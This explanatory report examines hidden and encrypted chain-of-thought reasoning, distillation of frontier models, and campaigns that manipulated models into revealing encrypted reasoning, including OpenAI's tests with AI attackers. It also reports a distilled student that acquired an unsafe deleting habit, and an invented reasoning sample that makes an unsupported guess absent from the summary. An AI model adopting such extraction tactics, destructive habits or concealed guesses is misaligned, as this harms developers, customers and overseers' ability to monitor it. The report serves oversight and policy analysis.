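# Hidden chain of thought: commercial secrecy and outside oversight of AI reasoning

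## What is hidden reasoning, and who can read it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. In this text, called the chain of thought or simply the reasoning, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes drops it for another. Most leading models now do this, and the large American companies that sell them keep the text private. Customers get an encrypted copy that only the company can open, with or without a summary.

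The companies say that secrecy stops rivals from copying their models. Critics object that secrecy takes away the best evidence outsiders have of what a model is doing and why. Some want pluralistic oversight, meaning scrutiny by many independent parties with different interests, not only by the company and the evaluators it picks. A more modest proposal would give outsiders access only to the reasoning of non-frontier models, which are clearly less capable than the best available because they are older or smaller.

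The programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that training gets a model to write its reasoning into a scratchpad as part of its response, before the final answer. A special marker opens the scratchpad, and software outside the model sorts the text that follows into a separate stream. OpenAI tells customers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one).

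### One question, three texts

In an invented case, an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The shop refunds the delivery charge on standard orders that are more than three working days late. On a Wednesday, a customer writes that a parcel due the previous Thursday still hasn't come, and asks for the delivery charge back. The model has the shop's rules and the order record.

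| Raw reasoning | Reasoning summary | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Due Thursday, now Wednesday. Six days. No, working days: Fri, Mon, Tue, Wed. Four. Rule is more than three, so refund. Wait, standard delivery only. Record doesn't give the delivery type. Most orders are standard. Go with standard. Keep it short, apologise. | Checking the refund policy. I'm counting the working days since the due date and comparing the delay with the shop's rule. | I'm sorry about the delay. Your parcel is four working days late, so we will refund your delivery charge. |

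Raw reasoning is the chain of thought exactly as the model produced it, including any mistakes. A reasoning summary is a shorter account of it, usually written by another model. The guess about the delivery type appears only in the raw reasoning.

Real summaries look much like the invented one, and readers could easily mistake them for the raw reasoning because they tend to use the first person. Google's *Thinking* includes a sample for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 that runs to several paragraphs and contains the line "My gut tells me to try factoring". Near the top, the page offers a view of "the full thinking process", but further down it calls the same display a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to reasoning in its Claude models, states more plainly that what a customer sees is "never the raw chain of thought" and that a different model writes the summary.

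Even the raw text may not truly explain the answer. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and a model may also do some of its reasoning without text. Monitorability, a broader notion, is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from whatever the overseer can observe. Someone with only the summary and the answer can observe less than someone who also has the raw text, though how much less is an empirical question.

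### How encrypted reasoning travels

The shop in the example is a customer, meaning that it builds its product on another company's model. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to its reasoning. The shop's software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives results through an interface called an API.

Now suppose the model does not yet have the order record. The shop's software sends the buyer's message, the shop's rules and a list of tools the model may call, including one that looks up orders. The model reasons on the developer's servers, then produces a request to look up the order instead of an answer. The shop receives that request, a summary if it has asked for one, and a block of apparently random characters. This block is encrypted reasoning, which is the raw reasoning in a form that only the developer can decrypt.

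The shop's software looks up the order and sends a second request containing the conversation so far, the order record, and the unchanged block. The developer's server decrypts the block and puts the raw reasoning back into the model's input, and the model continues from where it stopped. Any further reasoning comes back in another block.

Google's *Thought signatures* compares the block to a "save state". Without it, the model would have the order record but not the steps that led to the lookup, and Gemini 3 models reject a request if a required block is missing. Carrying reasoning forward does seem to improve results, though the one figure OpenAI has given is modest. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, when the earlier reasoning was included and the prompt and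 setup stayed the same.

The developer can store the reasoning itself, and often does. OpenAI and Google both offer a mode in which their servers store the conversation, including the reasoning, and the customer sends back only an identifier. But an API can also work without storing anything between requests, and some customers require this for legal or contractual reasons. These "zero data retention" customers store the encrypted block themselves and send it back with their next request. OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it to generate the response and then discards it, without ever writing it to disk.

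Encryption lets the customer hold the reasoning without reading it. If a developer kept no records and only withheld the text, the reasoning would be lost by the time the second request arrived. Encryption also guards against changes. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and found that altering the encrypted data produced an error when the block went back to the server. Anthropic also points to privacy in *Preserved thinking*, since reasoning can contain private information and encryption hides it from anyone who inspects a shared or leaked transcript.

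Developers have lately tightened the rules on where a block will work. OpenAI drops it if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also drops it if somebody has edited the conversation before it. Anthropic introduced a similar check for API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, and applies it to every account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The check causes problems for honest customers, because ordinary software also edits earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic acknowledges this and offers substitutes.

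Both companies describe these rules as a protection against distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one does. The rules are aimed at adversarial distillation, which is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer.

Reasoning does not have to be hidden for customers to send it back to the developer. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also has customers of its Kimi K3 model return the reasoning unchanged, but in readable text.

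### Who can read what

Other people decide how much of the reasoning an end user, such as the buyer in the example, can see. In a developer's own chat application, the user sees whatever account of the reasoning it displays. In a product like the shop's assistant, the shop decides whether to pass on a summary. Anthropic is also testing a middle setting for customers, in which people watching an agent work see short progress notes while the reasoning stays hidden.

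Business customers get somewhat more, but not the raw text. They can request summaries, though OpenAI may first ask them to verify their organisation. They can also see how many reasoning tokens were used, and they pay for all of them. In the 2025 guide, OpenAI asked its o4-mini model for a joke. The response used 148 output tokens, 128 of them for reasoning, and the summary field was empty. Asking a model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either. On several recent Claude models, such a request can end in a refusal that Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction".

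It is unclear whether a large customer can negotiate for more access to the reasoning. Patrick McCanna, a user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, looked for the reasoning in a saved session and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna reported in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic's documentation offered the full output under an enterprise agreement. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, but this would not rule out a private contract.

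Contracted evaluators are outside testers whom a developer engages to examine a model. What they can read depends on the developer's terms, which can differ between evaluators. The API guides describe settings for customers, so they do not establish what evaluators can read. Similarly, a government agency that tests models by agreement can read what the agreement allows. An agency with neither an agreement nor the legal power to demand the text can buy access and see what other customers see.

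Only the developer's staff can read raw reasoning in the ordinary course of business, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer holds the key. The developer's internal rules determine which employees may look. An exception is when OpenAI retains no data, so that the only lasting copy of the reasoning is with the customer, who cannot open it. Other arrangements leave a copy on both sides. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, says in its *Reasoning* that it sends encrypted reasoning by default but can still store the reasoning on its own servers.

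### From o1 to the present

Hiding the chain of thought began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, quotes OpenAI as writing on 12 September that a hidden chain of thought, if "faithful and legible", would let the company "read the mind" of the model. Users of the chat application saw a summary of the reasoning, but API customers did not, although they paid for every reasoning token. OpenAI hid the reasoning partly for commercial reasons and partly because it wanted to leave the reasoning unpoliced so that it would stay candid.

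DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, by contrast showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. People liked this, and the post says it put pressure on Western developers to be more open. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its full thinking except for passages withheld for safety.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, surveyed the field that March and found that companies had no common rule on showing reasoning. DeepSeek and OpenAI both charged API customers for reasoning at the same rate as for the answer, but only DeepSeek sent them the reasoning. The gap had narrowed in the chat applications, since OpenAI had begun to display some reasoning after DeepSeek released R1, and xAI's Grok 3 displayed its reasoning even to free users. The comparison of the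 applications is based on the researchers' own trials, so it is only indicative. Given the same mathematical puzzle, DeepSeek's application tended to show long reasoning full of "Wait" and "But", while OpenAI's showed a short account that sometimes looked like a summary.

Anthropic's open phase was brief. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* explains that, starting with the Claude 4 models of May 2025, customers received a summary and an encrypted copy of the full thinking. At first this changed little in practice. Anthropic said at the launch that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, and that it would display the rest in full. Google moved in the same direction at about the same time. An edition of its *Gemini thinking* written for a May 2025 preview model lists "thought summaries" as an experimental feature.

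Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's customers got the summary automatically, and its first few lines were more detailed than the rest. From Opus 4.7 onwards, they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI at first gave API customers nothing, then added summaries on request in 2025, so by 2026 the two companies had nearly the same policy.

### Present practice

Google also withholds the full reasoning. Its API returns only a summary, although Google bills for all the reasoning. According to the current edition of Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary is optional and every step of reasoning carries an encrypted signature. SpaceXSI does much the same for Grok 4.7, according to documentation it updated on 23 November 2026.

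The main Chinese developers, by contrast, return readable reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a response with two readable fields, one for the chain of thought and one for the answer, and the Chinese-language edition of DeepSeek's guide describes the same arrangement for the company's deepseek-flash model. Moonshot also returns readable reasoning, though the guide to its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, says only that the reasoning "may be returned".

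| Developer and models | What the customer can read | What the customer receives encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | A summary, on request | Full reasoning, by default when OpenAI stores nothing |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary, on request | Full reasoning, with every thinking block |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 | A summary, on request | A representation of the reasoning, with every step |
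| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | A summary | Reasoning, with every response from its main API |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | The chain of thought itself | Nothing; the reasoning is plain text |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The reasoning itself, which "may be returned" | Nothing; the reasoning is plain text |

A developer can hide a model's reasoning only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training, and whoever runs the model sees everything it writes. In the manual for LightLLM, a program that runs downloaded models, *Reasoning Parser* shows the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as plain text between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the answer.

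OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI advises people who run these models on how to pass along the raw reasoning, but says that the models on its own servers "will not offer this feature for the time being".

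## What does a competitor gain from the raw reasoning?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought. It did not spell out the argument, but it is easy to infer. Reasoning ability is expensive to create, and raw reasoning is unusually good material for training another model, so a developer that shows its raw reasoning lets rivals buy the ability for little more than the price of using the API.

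This argument has a gap, because a rival can train on a model's answers even if the developer hides the raw reasoning, and can now train on the summaries too. Hiding the raw reasoning protects only what a rival's model would learn from it beyond what the answers and summaries provide. The commercial case for hiding it depends on how large that difference is.

### Why worked steps teach more than answers

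Developers create reasoning ability largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes whatever led to the successes more likely. This is slow on hard problems, because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and be graded only once, at the end. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10 = 1/1,024), and the failures will teach it very little.

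The computing for reasoning training need not be expensive. DeepSeek said R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million it had spent on the model it started from. But these figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and a competitor that copies the reasoning also avoids much of that expense.

Distillation replaces the search with imitation. The student predicts each token of a text that the teacher wrote, and training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's token. A worked solution to the ten-step problem contains all ten steps in order, so training corrects the student at each one. Each step is also fairly easy to predict from the one before, whereas the student may be unable to predict the answer directly from the question.

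The invented example of the late parcel shows this on a small scale. The final answer told the buyer that the parcel was four working days late. A student model trained on thousands of such answers has to infer that weekends don't count. The raw reasoning contains the first count of six days, the correction to four, and the check on the type of delivery. It also contains the unsupported guess about the delivery type, so the student might well learn to make such guesses too. The summary mentions counting the working days but doesn't show the steps.

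A student model trained on reasoning writes out its own working, so it spends more computation on each problem than one trained on bare answers, which tends to answer straight away. Unsurprisingly, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls chain-of-thought outputs "a prime target".

### Early results

Microsoft researchers had some evidence for this by 2023. They trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 and other OpenAI output. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it more than doubled the score of Vicuna-13B, a model of the same size trained on ordinary chat conversations. However, Orca also had far more training examples, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the explanations.

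DeepSeek made a cleaner comparison in the January 2025 paper that introduced R1. The company trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other was trained only to imitate about 800,000 samples that the team had prepared with R1, most of which contained reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the copy with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and the copy trained to imitate scored 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 40.2% and 57.2%.

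The imitator still fell short of R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek's team concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A leading developer therefore loses lead time, because a rival can close most of the gap by imitation but will struggle to overtake by imitation alone.

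Days later, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* showed how little material a copier might need. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and collected the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote for each one, which Google's API still returned at the time. Training another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. AIME has only 30 questions, so the full rise was from eight correct answers to seventeen.

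A thousand worked examples can hardly contain much mathematics. The researchers suspected that the Qwen model's original training had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples brought out an ability it partly had. If so, s1 is good evidence that a competitor can use raw reasoning at little expense, but weaker evidence that raw reasoning gives a model new knowledge. Like DeepSeek's experiment, s1 also didn't test a model trained on summaries, which are what a rival can get from most American developers today.

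### Summaries against raw reasoning

OpenAI has now run that comparison, published on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 took the scores below from OpenAI's charts for its article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

The teacher was a model of the "Astra class", OpenAI's most capable line, and it worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the full raw reasoning. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct results, and tested their cybersecurity skills on SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs used in web browsers. OpenAI also varied the reasoning budget, a cap on how much the student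 could write, from about 16,000 to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on raw reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 |
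| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% | +7.8 |

At the largest budget, the student trained on raw reasoning scored 37% higher than the other student on ExploitBench and about a quarter higher on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning. The teacher's tasks had been defensive, yet the student got better at exploiting weaknesses. OpenAI concludes that full reasoning obtained in bulk, even from authorised work, could pass on skills that go well beyond that work.

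The student trained on summaries still ended with 73% of the raw-reasoning student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning added 12.3 points to its ExploitBench score and 29.1 to its SEC-bench Pro score, both more than the raw-reasoning student's final lead. It also beat the scores the raw-reasoning student had before reinforcement learning. A competitor that has only summaries but can afford some reinforcement learning is therefore at a disadvantage, but can still compete.

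It is hard to tell whether more reinforcement learning would eliminate the advantage. The gap between the students narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench.

The reversal at the small budget is the oddest result in the table. Moving from the small budget to the largest added 22.4 points to the ExploitBench score of the student trained on raw reasoning, but only 8.2 to that of the student trained on summaries. Raw reasoning probably teaches a student to work at length, so a tight cap cuts it off before it finishes, while summaries teach it to be brief. If so, raw reasoning is worth most to a rival who wants to compete on long, difficult tasks, and may be worth nothing to one who wants a fast, cheap model.

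These results come from one starting model and one field, and OpenAI, which measured them, has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI says it will test other students and training procedures. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores without margins of error and includes neither the starting model's own score nor that of a student trained only on answers, so readers cannot tell how much a student learned from the summaries. The programmer Andrew O'Shei describes the same ordering in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) but rejects the policy OpenAI bases on it, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what their systems did.

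Despite these doubts, the experiment is the best direct evidence for the commercial case, and it supports a moderate version of it. Hiding raw reasoning denies a rival a useful part of what it could learn, at least on hard tasks, but the rival can still learn a good deal without it.

### Copied abilities without the safeguards

OpenAI chose hacking tests because developers increasingly present distillation as a danger to the public as well as to their own revenue. They argue that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

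The stakes are clearest in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trains such models to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs that check their inputs and outputs. Someone who copies the outputs does not get those programs, which stay on OpenAI's servers. A copier looking for good solutions to coding problems also has no reason to collect refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models may keep strong coding skills while learning little or nothing from the source model's safety training.

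Some experimental evidence indirectly supports this. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to students built on an American model. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on those sensitive in China than on matched controls. The students got better at finance but were no more censored than the American model had been before training. If distilling financial skill does not transfer censorship, distilling coding skill may not transfer refusals either. The paper comes from CTGT, a company that sells models to financial firms and has a stake in the finding.

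Other behaviour does pass from teacher to student. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 study by Dang and colleagues in which a student picked up an unsafe habit of deleting things. The habit appeared in 100% of cases, against 5% for the baseline, and filtering suspicious keywords out of the training data did not prevent it. Perhaps a student picks up habits that are part of how the teacher does the training tasks, but not habits that those tasks never call on. Either way, a developer who copies a model cannot count on the copy inheriting the teacher's caution, and the copy will be about as safe as that developer makes it.

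So it would be an overstatement to say that copies have no safeguards. Yong and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction and explosives than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did, and that $500 of further training could remove its safeguards. These findings are worrying, but they do not establish that distillation caused the weakness. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whether or not its abilities came from distillation.

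Another security argument concerns who holds the copied model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation helps China's AI industry to remain "an even faster follower", and links a Chinese military unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan to a system that runs on DeepSeek. A contributor to the legal and policy site Just Security likewise argues that, apart from the damage to American firms, the US government has its own interest in keeping extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. This argument would hold even if the copy refused every request from criminals. But it applies to abilities that a rival extracts by any route, including from ordinary answers. It supports hiding the reasoning in particular only as far as there is evidence that the reasoning adds to what a rival can learn from the answers. For dangerous skills, that evidence is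 mainly OpenAI's two hacking tests.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

American developers say rivals are already copying them on a large scale. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of breaching its terms of service by extracting abilities from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said distillation can give a competitor powerful abilities far faster and more cheaply than independent development would.

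By Anthropic's account, only some of this traffic was an attempt to collect written reasoning. The company says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried in a later phase to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. MiniMax accounted for the other 13 million, roughly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says that all three campaigns targeted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and tool use, but it reports no attempt by MiniMax to extract the reasoning text itself. MiniMax may have wanted only ordinary outputs, and if so, those must also be very useful to a copier.

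Anthropic counted enough exchanges to matter, given that DeepSeek's own team used 800,000 samples for its distilled models and s1 used 1,000. But nobody outside the accused companies knows how many of those exchanges ended up in a training set.

Anthropic said it had identified the three companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and that industry partners had confirmed this in some cases. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations.

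DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge during peer review of a paper on R1, which the journal *Nature* published in 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted, however, that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text generated by other companies' models.

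The dispute became diplomatic in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. Officials named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the models they said Moonshot had copied. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote, as quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless, and noted that copyright does not cover a model's output.

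Xian's point about timing is valid but limited. Nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in two weeks, so Fable 5 cannot have supplied most of K3's ability. But it could still have supplied material for a late round of training, which took s1's researchers less than half an hour on a much smaller model. The dates also don't rule out that Moonshot used older American models.

In September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, along with the three Chinese companies that Anthropic had already accused. The agencies wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that their more advanced tactics included extracting the chain of thought. They called distillation the core of the companies' development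 strategy.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the quantities. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. That many tokens could make a real difference in the final stages of training, where developers shape reasoning, but they could not replace the rest of the training. The agencies also say that copiers "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less, but their executive summary gives no figure for either saving.

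In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI accused users of manipulating its models into writing out raw reasoning that the company had encrypted. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. These were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, and attributed a "core cluster" of it to people working on behalf of Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since tightened their defences, and Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less.

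It seems well established that somebody was trying to extract OpenAI's reasoning, since outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August. The link to Moonshot is less certain. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for it and declined to share more "for security reasons".

Even a proven link would not show how much the extracted text improved any model Moonshot later released. Anthropic says its fullest record of a campaign is the one for MiniMax. It says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, followed it through to launch, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But Anthropic does not allege that this campaign extracted Claude's reasoning text, and it has not published a measurement of how much MiniMax's model gained.

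## How much protection does hiding give?

A rival that can't read a model's raw reasoning can still train on the model's answers, on its reasoning summaries, or on the readable reasoning of an open-weight model. It can also do more reinforcement learning of its own. The protection hiding gives is therefore the difference in quality between the model the rival could build with the raw reasoning and the best one it could build by combining these alternatives.

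Final answers alone are the poorest substitute for full reasoning as training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares small student models trained on each. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% when trained on the reasoning and 6.1% when trained only on answers. On the harder MATH set, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of the drop probably occurs because the student learns from its training examples to state a result without working it out. A commercial model's answer often includes an explanation, so a real rival would have better training data than bare answers.

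Summaries are more useful. OpenAI's student trained on them ended with 73% to 80% of the other student's score, and Anthropic found a narrower gap in programming. According to the Chinese financial journalist 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries got 89% of the other's score but failed 44% more tasks, which may matter more to a customer choosing between them. 许 doesn't give the student's score before this training, so it isn't clear how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries.

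### Reconstructed reasoning

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether a rival could do better by filling in the text missing from the summaries than by using them as they are. They trained a model to write detailed reasoning that fits a given question, answer and summary, and then trained student models on these reconstructions. A reconstruction need not match what the teacher wrote, as long as a student can learn from it.

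The teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model whose reasoning OpenAI hides. The students were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. MATH500 contains competition-level mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training material | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
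|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student as it was) | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from both | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek R1's readable reasoning | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |

The paper emphasises that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on the reconstructions, but 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries. Most of that 36-point gap comes from the damage done by the answers and summaries, since Llama scored 42.1% before either kind of training. A copier would discard the damaged model, so a fairer measure of what it gained is the reconstructions' 10.3-point improvement over the original Llama.

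One likely reason summaries do harm here is that they tend to mention steps without carrying them out, and a student that imitates them does the same. OpenAI's student, which did learn from summaries, also did badly at first, scoring 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro. It recovered after some reinforcement learning, which Zhang and colleagues did not use.

The last row of the table shows the results of training on R1's reasoning, which anyone can read. Llama did better after training on it than on the reconstructions. Qwen did equally well with either on JEEBench and slightly worse with R1's reasoning on MATH500. The researchers note that R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a rival had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini. In this case, hiding GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning would have protected almost nothing even if reconstruction had failed.

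Some large companies distill from open-weight models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled largely from Chinese ones. If those Chinese models learned from American models, as the American companies allege, then one successful copier that releases its model openly can make part of the hidden ability available to everyone in readable form.

Reconstructing hidden reasoning should help a copier more when the teacher is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the copier can read. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues trained the reconstructing model on the reasoning of a much weaker model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Qwen then scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% when it learned directly from the weak model's reasoning. Llama gained 5.5 points on JEEBench but nothing on MATH500.

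To compare reconstructions with real reasoning, the researchers used R1 as the teacher and treated its reasoning as hidden. They again gave the copier only the weak model to learn from. Llama scored 50.2% on MATH500 with reconstructions and 59.6% with R1's real reasoning. Qwen scored 36.3% and 43.7% on JEEBench. In both cases, training on reconstructions improved the student's score about half as much as training on the real reasoning. But on JEEBench, Llama did as well with reconstructions as with the real reasoning.

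Most of this gain depended on the summaries. When the copier had only R1's answers, Llama's improvement on MATH500 shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7, and Qwen's on JEEBench from 8.0 to 1.4. A developer that shows summaries therefore loses some of the protection of hiding the raw text. Making the summary optional doesn't help, because a copier can ask for it.

These students were small, and the tests were mostly mathematics, science and short programming problems. The programming results were poor. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 13.1% to 8.8% after training on the R1 reconstructions, and training on R1's true reasoning lowered it too. None of the tests resembled a long job of hundreds of steps, where a short summary and a final result probably leave much more to guess. But the experiment was cheap. Ten thousand questions to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173, and Qwen's scores were still rising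 when the researchers increased the number to 15,000.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse result for the developers. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on summaries that another model had expanded performed about as well as those trained on full reasoning. The teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that a gap of 8 to 10 points remained after reinforcement learning. The two results may not conflict. OpenAI gave its student the summaries without expanding them, used only light reinforcement learning, and tested difficult hacking tasks. The researchers who found no gap could not train students larger than 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, and avoided the most capable teachers partly for safety reasons. No published experiment combines expanded summaries, a frontier teacher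 and long tasks. Until one does, the case for hiding is fairly good for long, difficult work and weak for problems like those in MATH500.

### What the defences achieve

Hiding the reasoning also gives no protection if the text gets out. In 2026, outsiders extracted hidden reasoning from commercial services, including OpenAI's, and the developers responded with stronger defences.

OpenAI tested its defences internally by having six AI models play the attacker. The models saw only what an outside user would see, and changed their approach as the target responded. 日本時事新聞 reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

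These are large improvements, but OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, so the test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how well the defences would work against a skilled human team working for months.

An attacker with a low success rate can still collect a useful amount of text by making enough attempts. The s1 experiment needed only 1,000 examples of reasoning. If every success produced one usable example, a copier would have needed about 4,400 attempts at the old rate of 22.9%, and would need about 110,000 at the new rate of 0.9%. An operation like those Anthropic described in February, which generated millions of exchanges, could make that many attempts, but only if its accounts stayed open long enough. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

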